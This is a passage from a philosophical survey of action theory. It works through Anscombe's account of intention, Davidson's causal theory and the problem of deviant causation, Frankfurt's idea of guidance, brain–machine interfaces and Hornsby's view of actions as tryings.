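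In §8 Anscombe defines one class of involuntary movements without using the word "voluntary", using only the ideas of a bodily movement, a cause and knowledge without observation.

The gut contracts in waves to push food along, and people know about these movements only by observation. A patient who watches them on a screen knows about them in the same way as the doctor beside him. People know about the jerk on falling asleep without observation, but they could learn its cause only by observation. Anscombe can use these two features of the jerk to define a class of movements.

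A start belongs in neither group. In Anscombe's example, someone jumps back and says that a crocodile's leap and loud bark made him jump. He saw and heard the crocodile, but he did not have to observe that it was making him jump, as he might observe a draft slamming a door. Anscombe calls causation that a person knows about without observation "mental causality". To exclude the start, which is as involuntary as the jerk, she adds the rule that someone who mentions only a mental cause has not answered the question "Why?" in her sense.

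| Movement | Does the person know about it without observation? | What can the person say about why it happened? | Is it intentional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction of the gut | No | Only what observation shows | No |
| Jerk on falling asleep | Yes | Only what observation shows | No |
| Start at a crocodile | Yes | A mental cause, without observing the causation | No |
| Raising an arm to stop a bus | Yes | A reason | Yes |

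Speaks tests a simpler version of the account, on which someone acts intentionally if she knows without observation both what she is doing and what is causing it. A person who falls because she is dizzy may know both, but she is not falling intentionally. Anscombe's summary in §16 avoids this counterexample because dizziness is a cause and not a reason, but it then depends heavily on how reasons differ from mental causes. She says a reason concerns something future, interprets the action or involves an idea of good or harm, as revenge does. She also admits the difference is not always sharp. If a man puts something down because another man told him to, he might be jumping at a shout or following an instruction, and many cases lie somewhere between.

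### The man at the pump

In §23 Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house's drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house are the leaders of a great state, who are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The man at the pump knows about the poison and wants them dead.

Many descriptions of what he is doing are true. He is sweating, wearing out his shoes, casting a shadow on some rocks and making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm. To find the descriptions under which he is acting intentionally, we can ask him why he is moving his arm, and then ask "Why?" again about each answer. This gives a series:

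1. He is moving his arm up and down with his fingers around the pump handle.
2. He is operating the pump.
3. He is replenishing the water supply.
4. He is poisoning the inhabitants.

He does each of these things as a means to the next, but Anscombe argues that he is performing only one action, which has four descriptions. Since his hand is on the handle and the pump works, moving his arm *is* operating the pump, not a separate action that comes before it. Since the pipes lead to the tank, moving his arm is also replenishing the water supply. We can say that he has four intentions or that he has one, to poison the inhabitants, which includes the others as means.

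The series can continue to an aim such as putting better people in power. The man is pumping with that intention, but that aim does not give us another description of what he is now doing. It would be odd to say that he is already putting them in power, because too much still has to happen.

The shadow and the clicking do not belong in the series. If the man had not noticed the rhythm of the clicking, he would reject the question of why he was beating it out. But if he noticed it and began working the handle to keep it up because it amused him, he would be beating it out intentionally, though an observer might hear no change.

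In section 25, Anscombe changes the story so that the man knows the water will poison the people in the house, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She says this does not answer the question of why he is poisoning them in the way that would make the poisoning intentional. So an agent can know he is doing something without doing it intentionally in her sense. But she does not think he can choose his intentions simply by telling himself a convenient story, and others can partly check what he says against what he does.

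Anscombe noticed only after finishing this analysis that she had found the same order Aristotle described in practical reasoning, which begins with something a person wants and works toward something the person can do now. Donald Davidson later used the point about descriptions to argue that we never do more than move our bodies, a conclusion that Campbell calls extremely unlike Anscombe.

### Why an extra feature would not help

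In §19 Anscombe argues that no extra feature present at the time of an action makes it intentional. She supposes there is such a feature, *I*, and considers a man picking up a hammer. His muscles contract, but contracting them is not normally what he is doing intentionally, and he may not know which muscles they are. If *I* accompanies the contraction and makes him act intentionally, it must also determine which intentional action he performs, such as picking up a hammer rather than testing his grip. But nothing about the man and his muscles, taken by themselves at that moment, determines a description that mentions a hammer, so it would be a lucky accident if the right *I* ever accompanied the right movement.

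Perhaps it is no accident, because the man expects his muscular contractions to make him grasp the hammer, and this expectation produces the right *I*. Anscombe replies that he may not even be aware of the contractions. Or perhaps he has noticed that things go as he wants when *I* occurs, and so he brings *I* about. But then bringing about *I* is an intentional action, and we would need a second *I* to explain it.

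As *Anscombe's Intentions* points out, Anscombe changed this example in 1958. In the first printing, the man guessed that the movement of his hand would result in its grasping the hammer. She may have realized that, on her own view, moving the hand and grasping the hammer are one action under two descriptions, so it would be misleading to say that one results from the other.

The argument works well if *I* is a feeling or some physical feature of the man that is not about anything. Speaks raises a harder case for it, in which someone waves because she intends to greet a friend. Her intention is already about greeting, so it can help determine which description applies, and it is no accident that she has it, since she has seen her friend. Similarly, the man with the hammer intends to pick it up because he sees it and wants to drive in a nail, and his intention can affect his muscles without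 his knowing about them. So the argument does not rule out the view that intentions cause actions. Anscombe is still right that what is in the agent at the time cannot settle everything he is doing, since whether the man at the pump is poisoning anyone depends partly on the pipes.

In §20, Anscombe considers whether "intentional" could describe a style of moving, much as "sad" describes a face. She rejects this because the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, whereas whether a face is sad does not depend on how it is described.

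### "I do what happens"

Anscombe says that a woman opening a window knows what she is doing without observation. Yet she seems to need to see the window open, just as anyone else in the room would. It may therefore seem that she knows two things, her intention directly and what happens to the window by looking.

In §29 Anscombe considers two ways of developing this idea. In one, the agent directly knows an act of willing, or at most a movement of her body, and everything else is a result that she willed and then observes. Anscombe calls this account mad. The only sense she can give to willing something to happen is staring at it and willing it to move, and if she willed her arm to move in that way, it would stay where it was. People say that they can move an arm by an act of will but not a matchbox. Anscombe replies that she can easily move a matchbox with her hand. Bayne (2005), in *Elizabeth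 Anscombe and the Classical Will*, contrasts her with James, who held that willing a distant table to slide across the floor is as genuine as willing to write, although the table does not move.

The other proposal is that a person really does, in the intentional sense, whatever she thinks she is doing. If she thinks she is moving her toe and it stays still, she has still moved it "in a sense", and it is just good luck when the toe moves too. Anscombe finds a similar thought in the *Tractatus*. But if only the intention definitely happens, Anscombe asks where the intention is to be found. If it consists of words the person says to herself, she might fail to produce the words she intended.

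Someone who can ride a bicycle or swim the butterfly knows what she is doing but, as Speaks points out, may have very little idea how her body does it. So it would not help to say that the person directly knows how she sets the movement going.

Anscombe's formula is "I do what happens". When a woman opens a window, she is doing the same thing that others see happening, though she knows it without observation. Anscombe reports that everyone who heard the formula found it paradoxical, and she tries to make it less so by considering what happens when an agent is wrong.

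In §32, Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the list and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he would not correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. When an agent says what she is doing, her words are like the shopping list. If she says to herself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, she has made what Anscombe, following an ancient text she attributes to Theophrastus, calls a mistake in performance, as opposed to a mistake in judgment. Campbell notes that John Searle later turned this contrast into the metaphor of "direction of fit", which people often wrongly attribute to Anscombe.

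The comparison with a list has limits. Anscombe imagines a man who says he is replenishing a water supply, unaware that the pipe has a hole in it. His statement fails, as an order can fail when it assumes something false. But someone who really contradicted him would reply "Oh no, you aren't" and go off to make a hole in the pipe. Anscombe admits that this does not solve the problem, because we can treat what the agent says as a kind of order and still wonder why we should call it knowledge of what is happening.

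### Practical knowledge

Practical knowledge is an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, and this knowledge sets the standard her action must meet. Anscombe contrasts it with speculative knowledge, which depends on the facts, as a detective's record of what a shopper buys does. She thinks modern philosophers have tried to treat all knowledge as speculative.

In §45 Anscombe imagines someone who directs the building of a house entirely by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. If the workers carry out the orders, the director knows what they are building because he has decided what they should build, but they might not carry them out. Anscombe then considers writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She can say what she is writing without looking, although the chalk may fail to leave legible words. She recognizes that it would be strange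 for this to count as knowledge even when what is supposedly known is not the case.

Teichman accepts something close to this result. On his reading, a person who means to press Button A but presses Button B knows without observation that she is pressing Button A, and others can correct only her performance. This fits what Anscombe says about mistakes, but fits badly with her reason for speaking of knowledge, which was that we can distinguish someone who knows from someone who merely thinks he knows. It seems better to say that this person only thought she knew what she was pressing. Her mistake can still be in her performance, since she had no bad evidence to correct and needs to press a different button.

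In §48 Anscombe adopts Thomas Aquinas's formula that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". She says it holds when the description of an event is of a kind that can describe the execution of an intention, and the event actually is the execution of one. She adds that mistakes about what one is immediately doing have to be exceptional. People often eat something for their health without becoming healthier, but they are seldom wrong about whether they are eating.

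Teichman takes "cause" in its usual sense, so that a man's knowledge that he is eating beef helps bring about his eating it. Campbell says that the action depends on the agent's knowledge formally, meaning that the knowledge helps make the action the kind of thing it is, somewhat as the rules of chess make moving a piece of wood a move in a game. Anscombe's own explanation favors the formal reading. She says the formula means more than that practical knowledge is necessary for producing certain results. It means that without this knowledge, what happens would not count as the execution of an intention at all. Still, the two readings are compatible, because the knowledge could both affect what the body does and determine how we should describe it.

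The formal reading also helps with a problem Campbell raises. Anscombe says that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, and that agents know about them without observation, but she never explicitly says why the same actions should pass both tests. The connection is fairly clear in the pump case. The man knows that he is replenishing the water supply because he is moving his arm for that purpose. When he says what he is doing, he is already partly saying why he is moving his arm.

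### The six cases

Anscombe's account easily handles the ordinary case of raising an arm. The woman at the bus stop knows without looking that she is raising her arm. She is raising it to signal to the driver, and signaling to get the bus to stop.

Ogle's patient, whose paralyzed arm rose when he yawned, would reject the question "Why?" If he had feeling in the arm, he might have known without looking that it was rising, but he would have had to learn by observation that yawning caused it. The movement would then be in the same class as the jerk people make when falling asleep. If he had no feeling in the arm, he knew it was rising only because he saw it.

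The lifted arm is more difficult. Speaks imagines a woman in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She knows only by observation that it is moving, so Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply. Suppose instead that she has no mirror but can feel the movement normally. She then knows about it without observation, in Anscombe's sense. If someone asks why her arm is moving, she may say that the exercise is good for her shoulder, which sounds like a reason for acting. Anscombe can reply that this is her reason for letting the machine move her arm, and that she is not moving it herself. In §49 she allows that something can be voluntary without being the person's own doing, as when someone on the bank pushes your boat out into the river and you are pleased to go. This is the right answer, but it assumes that we can already tell doing something from letting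 it happen.

Anscombe's account easily separates the numb arm that falls from the arm that someone drops on purpose, though she does not discuss an anesthetized arm, and Bayne thinks that a comparison with a paralyzed person trying to move would have helped her. The patient with the numb arm may say that he was not aware of it falling or, if his eyes were open, that he saw it fall. A warning from the nurse would not change this, because he would be relying on her word. So he rejects the question "Why?". The woman who drops her arm can say that she wanted to rest her shoulder, or that she had no particular reason. Anscombe includes dropping something among the descriptions that can apply to both intentional and unintentional actions. So, like Wittgenstein, she does not need to find a special push when the woman's arm begins to fall.

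It is less clear that Anscombe has found what makes the two cases different. Suppose the injection blocks only the nerves that control the arm, so the patient can still feel it. He now knows without observation that his arm is falling, but he still does not lower it. Anscombe's account would give the right answer here too, because the patient would have to observe that the nurse had let go. But the reason for the answer has changed, even though the fact that seems to matter, his lack of control over the arm, has not.

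The distinction between mistakes in performance and mistakes in judgment helps with Landry's patient but does not fully cover his case. He says that he is moving his limb, and it stays still. His words are like an order that nobody has carried out, rather than the detective's inaccurate record. But it is hard to say that he performed badly, because Landry stopped him, like the person who hears that someone is replenishing the water supply and makes a hole in the pipe. Anscombe's remarks about the toe show that she would not say the patient moved his limb "in a sense". She says little about what he did do, which on Wittgenstein's account was to try.

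A combination of the two medical cases is harder for Anscombe to handle. Suppose a patient with a numb and paralyzed arm has his eyes shut and thinks he is holding the arm up, but a nurse is supporting it. The doctor asks him to let it drop. He decides to, and at that moment the nurse happens to let go. "I'm letting it drop," he says, "because you asked me to." He has not dropped his arm, even though he accepts the question "Why?" and gives a reason, and the arm does what he says he is making it do.

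Anscombe can point to her condition in §48 that the event must actually be the execution of an intention. She can also say that the patient does not know what he is doing, because he is right only by luck. Both replies seem correct. But the natural explanation of why the fall did not execute his intention, or why he was right only by luck, is the causal one that his decision made no difference to what his arm did.

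### Animals and people who cannot answer

Anscombe identifies intentional actions by a question, "Why?", that many agents cannot answer. A baby reaches for a cup before it can talk, and a woman who has lost language after a stroke may still put out her arm to stop a bus. The question can apply even when nobody asks it, so Anscombe has no difficulty with someone who acts alone or lies when answering. But it is harder to say what it means for the question to apply to someone who could not understand it.

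Anscombe thinks that animals have intentions but cannot express them, and she criticizes Wittgenstein for suggesting that they can. In a passage that *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020) discusses, she says that a cat's movements as it stalks a bird are hardly an expression of intention. We might as well say that a stalling car is expressing its being about to stop. People express intentions through language, or through movements they have given a conventional meaning.

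In §47 she explains why we still attribute intentions to cats. When a cat crouches and creeps along watching a bird, we say that it is stalking the bird. This is a wider description of what it is doing in crouching and creeping, much as "replenishing the water supply" is a wider description of what the man is doing in pumping. The cat also perceives the bird, and we can see what it does if it catches the bird. So we can ask why the cat is crouching and answer ourselves, though the cat cannot tell us what it is doing.

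This is a reasonable account of how we describe animals, but the cat cannot reject the question. If a sleeping cat's leg twitches, we judge the movement unintentional because it does not fit with anything the cat perceives or is trying to get. For animals, then, Anscombe relies on how a movement fits with others, and knowledge without observation has no clear part in the test. Speaks suspects that this knowledge is not fundamental in people either. He thinks that walking to the refrigerator intentionally explains how he can know without observation that he is doing it. The knowledge would then not be what makes the action intentional.

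A movement can fit in with others without being an action, as the gymnastics pupil's spasm did. A spasm could also move a cat's paw forward just as the cat was about to take its next step toward the bird. The paw would move at the right moment and in the right direction, and it would still be true that the cat was stalking the bird. But the cat would not have taken that step, and we can't explain this by what the cat would say if asked, since a cat can't answer.

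## Causal answers from 1963 onwards

We would naturally say that a spasm moved the cat's paw this time, but that the cat took its earlier steps because it wanted the bird. Around 1960, many philosophers would have denied that this "because" introduces a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they were so convinced that reasons cannot be causes that they would not have counted a man's decision to propose as a cause of his kneeling. The paper that did most to change this view was published in 1963 and is the first essay in Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

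### Melden's driver

One of Davidson's main targets was A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961), which discusses a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. Melden thought that when we mention the driver's motive, we describe his action more fully, as signaling, but do not say what caused it.

1. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect.
2. The driver's intention to signal is not logically distinct from his signaling intentionally, because he would not be doing that unless he intended to signal.
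3. So his intention does not cause his signaling.

Davidson replies that one event causes another however we describe them, whereas logical connections depend on the descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sunburn. We call a burn a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still separate. In the same way, we can describe the driver's movement as signaling because of the intention behind it, and the intention can still have caused the movement.

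Melden also challenged causal theorists to name an event that occurs in every case of intentionally raising an arm and in no other case. Davidson admits that there isn't one, but points out that no single kind of event causes every plane crash either. So the lack of a common experience, which Wittgenstein's survey in the *Brown Book* showed, is no objection to a causal theory. The cause doesn't have to be a striking experience either, since the driver may simply notice that his turn is coming up.

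Another objection was that causes require laws, and there seem to be no strict laws connecting reasons with actions. Two people threatened in the same way may do different things. Davidson agrees, but he thinks a law can cover two events without being stated in the words we use to describe them. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, nobody looks for a law about page numbers. Similarly, the law that connects a desire with an arm's rising might be about nerves and muscles.

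Melden feared that if desires cause our movements, we are helpless victims of what happens in us. Davidson answers that a cause need not be something that anyone does. A driver's wish to get home safely is not something he does, so it does not start the regress that threatens volitions.

### Two reasons for one action

These replies show only that reasons could be causes. Davidson argues that they are causes, starting from the fact that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut, and he also wants cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of his going, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson challenges anyone who denies that reasons are causes to say what makes that true. He answers that the desire for a haircut caused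 Larry to go and the desire for cream soda did not.

The same problem arises with the driver. He is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this would still be true if he raised it to wave to a friend on the pavement. So the surrounding circumstances Wittgenstein describes may give the driver a reason to raise his arm without making that the reason he raised it.

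We cannot always find out which reason an agent acted on by asking them. Davidson imagines that you are poisoning Charles, and that you want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. You may sincerely believe that you are acting out of mercy and be wrong. This is awkward for Anscombe's test, which relies on how people would answer if asked why they are acting.

The University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* points out that the main support for this view is that there seems to be no real alternative. The view is therefore only as strong as the arguments against its rivals.

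### The formula

Davidson describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Like Anscombe, he counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man's reason combines a "pro attitude" toward actions of some kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing fancy, with a belief that what he is doing is an action of that kind. He wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it, which explains why he flips the switch but not why he alerts the prowler.

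This gives an answer to the subtraction question. A movement of someone's body is an action if and only if there is some description *d* of it such that:

- (a) the person has a pro attitude toward actions with some feature *F*;
- (b) she believes that the movement, described as *d*, has *F*; and
- (c) this attitude and belief together cause the movement in the right way.

Subtracting the arm's going up therefore leaves a fact about the movement's causes. The raising is the same event as the arm's going up, with a certain history. Hornsby later disagreed with Davidson on this point. The formula leaves out the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, and Davidson thought a man could intentionally make carbon copies without knowing that he was succeeding.

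The formula deals well with the cases that troubled Wittgenstein and Anscombe. The gymnastics pupil had reasons to raise her arm when the spasm lifted it, but they did not cause the movement. When the nurse happened to let go of the patient's numb arm, his decision did not cause it to fall. The formula also correctly classes the deliberate drop as an action, because a woman's wish to rest her shoulder can cause her to stop holding up her arm, just as it can cause her to push. In Landry's case there is a desire and a belief but no movement, so there is no action, and the formula does not explain what the man did when he tried.

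### The climber

The causal answer now depends on the words "in the right way". In a 1973 paper, Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. He did not choose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally, even though the want and the belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen.

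The climber's case is an example of what philosophers call deviant causation, in which a desire or intention causes the matching movement, but in such a way that the movement is not an action.

| | Limp arm falls | Climber's grip loosens | Arm dropped on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person want this to happen? | Perhaps | He wants what it would bring | Yes |
| Does that want cause it? | No, the nurse lets go | Yes, by unnerving him | Yes |
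| Do the person's own muscles relax? | They were already limp | Yes | Yes |
| Could the person have held on at that moment? | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| Is it the person's action? | No | No | Yes |

In the second and third rows, the climber resembles the woman who drops her arm, because his own want makes his own muscles relax. But like the patient, he is unable to hold on, and this seems to be why he has not let go of the rope intentionally.

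We can make the patient's case more like the climber's. Suppose he is tired of having his limp arm in the air and wants it down, and the nurse sees this in his face and lets go out of kindness. His wish has now caused his arm to fall, but he still did not lower it. So the difficulty can arise without nervousness.

### Plans and the inside of the body

The causal chain can also go wrong after the body has moved. In another case that Davidson discusses, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally but did not kill his enemy intentionally. A popular remedy is to count the killing as intentional only if events followed the man's plan, and he had not planned to cause a stampede.

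In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that this remedy fails however detailed the plan is. He imagines a gunman, Ian, whose bullet goes exactly where he meant it to, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and steers it there. Everything matches Ian's plan, but Ian still did not kill the victim.

The remedy has a more basic problem with bodily movements, such as an arm's rising. Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, describes a resentful servant carrying a valuable vase. He wants to break it and believes that dropping it would do so. The thought makes him nervous, and he drops it. Pears calls the part of the process that ends with the movement of the body "the vestibule of agency". We can often detect deviant causation outside the vestibule by comparing what happened with what the agent intended, but we can't do this inside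 it, because someone who intends to open his hand has no plan for what his nerves will do. Crediting him with a general intention to set off whatever will make his hand open doesn't help, because the servant's nervousness did make his hand open and so would fit that intention too.

### Proximate causes

The problem remains even if we add an intention between the desire and the movement. People want many things that they never set about getting, and the climber had not decided anything, but we can change the example so that he decides to let go in a minute's time and the decision unnerves him at once. Davidson foresaw that even if the climber's belief and desire must first make him want to loosen his hold, we still have to say how that want must cause the loosening.

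Alfred Mele proposed that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. This rules out the climber's case, since his nervousness came in between. But something always comes between an intention and an arm's rising, including activity in the spinal cord and the contraction of muscles. If we allow those steps but exclude nervousness, we need to explain the relevant difference between them.

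Markus Schlosser suggests that nervousness breaks the connection because it is not about anything. The climber's intention was about letting go of a rope, but what it was about no longer mattered once it turned into mere agitation. Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, objects that the same is true of many parts of ordinary actions. As Di Nucci reports the argument, someone who kicks a ball makes many small leg movements that his wish to kick it causes, though the wish is not about them. The objection is fair, because a nerve signal is not about a ball either. But the signals in a good kick vary with where the player wants the ball to go, which suggests a better test.

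### Sensitivity and feedback

Christopher Peacocke (1979) and John Bishop (1989) required the movement to be sensitive to the agent's intentions and circumstances. Someone letting go of the rope on purpose would have opened his hand differently if he had found the rope stickier, and would have reached down to undo a safety latch if he had noticed one fastening the rope to his hips. The climber would have done neither, and his hand would have gone slack in any case. So we can accept nerve signals as a suitable link in the chain and reject nervousness, even though both come between the intention and the movement.

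This is an improvement. It does not require the agent to correct a movement while making it, which would be too strict. A flick of the finger is over before anyone can correct it, but how hard the finger moves can still depend on how hard the person meant to flick it.

Sensitivity is not enough by itself. The nurse holding up the limp arm might watch the patient's face, lower the arm as fast or as slowly as he would like, and stop when he looks uncomfortable. The movement would then be sensitive to his wishes in great detail, but she would be the one lowering the arm. Ruling out any process that passes through another person's decisions would give the right verdict, but it looks like an extra rule for awkward cases and needs an explanation.

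### Frankfurt's guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), which Di Nucci quotes at length, Harry Frankfurt argued against causal theorists that a movement is an action because the person is guiding it as it happens, not because of what came before it. A movement is purposive, in his sense, when some mechanism would correct it if anything pushed it off course. It is an action when the person is the one guiding it.

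The mechanism does not have to correct anything. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. This is a good model for the deliberate drop. Gravity brings the woman's arm down, but she could stop it halfway. The patient with the limp arm could not intervene, and neither could the climber, at least while he was unnerved.

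Guidance also helps explain action in animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Frankfurt's example of a spider that directly controls the movements of its legs as it walks across a table. The stalking cat guides its steps but not the spasm in its paw, and we can say so without asking what the cat would answer.

Still, we need to know when guidance belongs to the agent. As a room gets darker, a mechanism in a person's body keeps adjusting her pupils so that they widen, but she does not widen them. If we say that she is not the one adjusting them, we are already using the distinction we wanted to explain, between what she does and what merely happens in her.

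Guidance also seems to include too much. The healthy woman whose arm a machine moves in circles for the good of her shoulder might be able to stop the machine whenever she likes, and might be willing to finish the exercise herself if it broke down. Like the driver of the coasting car, she would be content with the movement and ready and able to intervene, but the machine would still be moving her arm. The woman who drops her arm is different because her arm began to fall when she decided to stop holding it up. To distinguish the two cases, we have to consider how the movement began as well as what the agent could do about it later.

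Di Nucci thinks that neither the climber nor the man whose shot stampedes the pigs acts intentionally, because both lack control. He concludes that we should give up causal theories and explain action by guidance. But he allows that causal mechanisms may make up guidance, and that desires and intentions may be among the causes of what we do. He rejects the claim that being caused by the right mental states is both necessary and sufficient for action. A causal theorist can accept much of what Frankfurt says by requiring that the agent's desire start the movement and keep guiding it, as Kieran Setiya does. More recent proposals try to describe this control in more detail, for example in terms of attention or the fine-grained intentions that govern the muscles.

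### Standing attitudes and triggers

A woman may spend three hours wanting to get home before she raises her arm to stop a bus. Her desire explains why she raises it, but not why she raises it at 5:42. Audi's recent answer to the subtraction question is that beliefs, desires and intentions are dispositions, which explain an action only together with an event that triggers them. He asks whether the trigger has to be a volition or could be a cue or some other ordinary event.

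In this case an ordinary event, her seeing the bus, seems to be enough. Davidson had said something similar about the driver who notices his turn. He added that we sometimes cannot name the event, just as we may know that a structural defect brought down a bridge without knowing what set off the collapse. This removes one motive for believing in volitions, the thought that something must happen when a person goes from merely wanting to acting.

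Appealing to a trigger does not solve the problem of the climber, who also has standing attitudes and a trigger, since the thought of letting go comes to him at a particular moment. Triggers help to explain when an action begins, but we still need to distinguish a trigger that leads a person to act from one that makes his hand go limp.

### An arm that moves through a machine

In a 2018 talk at the University of Oxford, the philosopher Buller applied these theories to brain–machine interfaces, devices that read signals from a person's brain and use them to move something. One of his main examples was Bill Kochevar, who was paralyzed below the neck in a bicycle accident. Surgeons placed implants in his motor cortex, the part of the brain most directly involved in movement, and electrodes in his arm. The system learned to recognize the brain activity that occurred when he imagined or attempted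 a movement, then stimulated his muscles to match. After eight years of paralysis, he could feed himself with his own arm. Devices of this kind mostly give the user no sense of touch, so people guide the movement by watching it.

Buller compared this with thought experiments about intermediaries. In one, a man's motor areas no longer respond to his intentions. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist monitors his brain and, whenever the man intends to make a movement, stimulates his motor areas to produce it. In another, a device replaces the neuroscientist, and the woman who has it knows about it.

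Kochevar does seem to raise his arm. It goes up because he means it to and goes where he wants, and he can watch it and change its course. He would also accept Anscombe's question "Why?" and might answer that he wanted a drink. The process is unusual, but Strümpell's patient could move his numb arm only with his eyes open, and we would not deny that he moved it. The case with the neuroscientist is different because she could decide not to cooperate, so whether the man's arm moves depends on her choice as well as his.

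So the right way for an intention to cause a movement cannot just be the normal biological way. Kochevar raises his arm even though it moves by means of wires and a computer. The climber's grip loosens entirely through his own nerves and muscles, but he does not let go on purpose.

Buller also distinguishes direct devices, which read the brain activity that would normally produce the movement, from indirect ones, which use some unrelated signal. With an indirect device, someone might in principle learn to walk by changing her heart rate. Buller suggests that the more arbitrary the signal, the less reliable and sensitive the movement is likely to be. A beginner whose device lifted her arm in response to her heart rate would be raising her arm by doing something else first, rather as a person can lift his right arm with his left hand. With practice, she might stop thinking about her heart and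 simply raise her arm. Similarly, Pears observes that an experienced typist types the letter S without knowing which finger she uses, though as a beginner she had to think about the finger.

### Purposes without causes

Some philosophers answer Davidson's challenge by holding that we explain an action by its goal, and that such explanations are not causal. To say which of two reasons a person acted on, they consider what she would have done if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon in which Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. She would still have eaten it if it had been only healthy, but not if it had been only delicious, so she ate it for her health.

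This works for Mary, and probably for Larry and his haircut. It works less well for someone who would have acted on either reason alone. If Larry would have gone to Gus for either the haircut or the soda alone, we cannot tell from this which he went for. Yet he may have forgotten about the soda that morning and gone only for the haircut. Löhrer and Sehon also say that the facts about Mary depend on her purposes and not on causal relations between her mental states and her movements. But if a change in what she wanted would have changed what her hand did, it is hard to see what more a causal theorist needs.

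Someone who explains actions by goals can correctly say that the climber's hand opened, but not in order to get rid of the other man. This is perhaps the most natural thing to say about the climber, but it restates how he differs from someone who lets go on purpose. It does not explain what about the climber and his hand made the difference.

In 1963 Davidson had hoped to complete the conditions for intentional action, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Anscombe, for work published in 1995, among those who doubt that anyone can do it. She thought Davidson could only assume that there was a right kind of causal connection. Tännsjö thinks we don't need a general criterion to recognize that something has gone wrong in the climber's case.

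Davidson continued to believe that reasons cause actions, and he was entitled to. A person who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if she cannot state the laws governing which blows break which windows. Similarly, we can know that a woman's wish to catch the bus made her raise her arm without being able to define the right way for a wish to do that. But answering the subtraction question requires explaining how she differs from the climber, whose wish also moved his hand, and the formula's only account of that difference is the phrase "in the right way".

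## Hornsby's answer in 1980: actions as tryings

The climber's want made his hand open, but he never tried to open it. Davidson's formula leaves out trying, since it mentions only what a person wants and believes and what these cause. Jennifer Hornsby, then a research fellow at Newnham College, Cambridge, made trying the center of her theory of action. She published the theory in 1980 in the article *Arm Raising and Arm Rising*, which she had read to a conference on Wittgenstein two years earlier, and at greater length in the book *Actions*.

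The article restates Wittgenstein's question in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. "I raised my arm" is true only if my arm rose, so the rising is a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, because someone else may have lifted the arm. Hornsby asks whether some further necessary condition, together with the arm's rising, is sufficient for my having raised it.

This question is clearer than Wittgenstein's because the further condition could be a fact about how the rising came about, rather than a separate ingredient that remains when the rising is gone. On Hornsby's theory, the fact is that my arm rose because I tried to raise it. She goes further and says that my raising of the arm *is* my trying to raise it.

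Steward (2001), in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, picks out three claims from *Actions*:

- Many actions are bodily movements, in the transitive sense of "movement".
- All actions are tryings.
- All actions occur inside the body.

Hornsby called the claim that actions occur inside the body the principal thesis of her book. Readers have found it the hardest of her claims to believe, and she later withdrew it.

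### Two senses of "movement"

For English verbs such as "move", "shake", "boil" and "melt", the transitive use implies the intransitive one. If Susan boiled some water, the water boiled. The noun "movement" has both senses, so Hornsby marks them with a small T and a small I. A transitive movement is a person's moving of her arm, and an intransitive movement is the arm's moving.

Philosophers who say that actions are bodily movements could mean transitive movements, such as a person's moving her arm, or intransitive ones, such as her arm's moving. Hornsby decides between them by considering what would answer the question "What did she do?" "She moved her arm" answers it, but "Her arm moved" tells us only what happened to the arm. Since actions are things that people do, Hornsby concludes that they are never intransitive movements. She does not claim that every answer to the question describes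 an action. "He was snoring" may tell us what a man was doing, though he was not doing it intentionally.

We would usually give a more informative answer, such as that she boiled some water. Hornsby relies on Anscombe's and Davidson's view that one action can have many descriptions. If a woman boils water by flicking a switch, and flicks the switch by moving her finger, then her boiling of the water is her moving of her finger. Almost every action is therefore a transitive movement. The exceptions include doing sums in one's head and standing still in a game of musical statues.

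The test does not refute Davidson, who thought that my raising my arm and my arm's going up are the same event. He could say that "Her arm went up" describes the right event in the wrong way. Similarly, if you ask which of my relatives I met this morning, "the postman" is a poor answer even if the postman is my uncle. To show that there are two events, Hornsby needs something true of one and not of the other. She argues that they are distinct because the raising causes the rising, and an event cannot cause itself.

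### The onlooker's doubts

Hornsby argues that a woman who raises her arm to stop a bus is trying to raise it, although hardly anyone would say so. The argument starts with someone who would say that she is trying.

Suppose an injection in the woman's shoulder paralyzed her arm that morning but has now completely worn off. Her brother thinks her arm is probably still paralyzed. When he sees the bus coming, he says, "She'll try to raise her arm."

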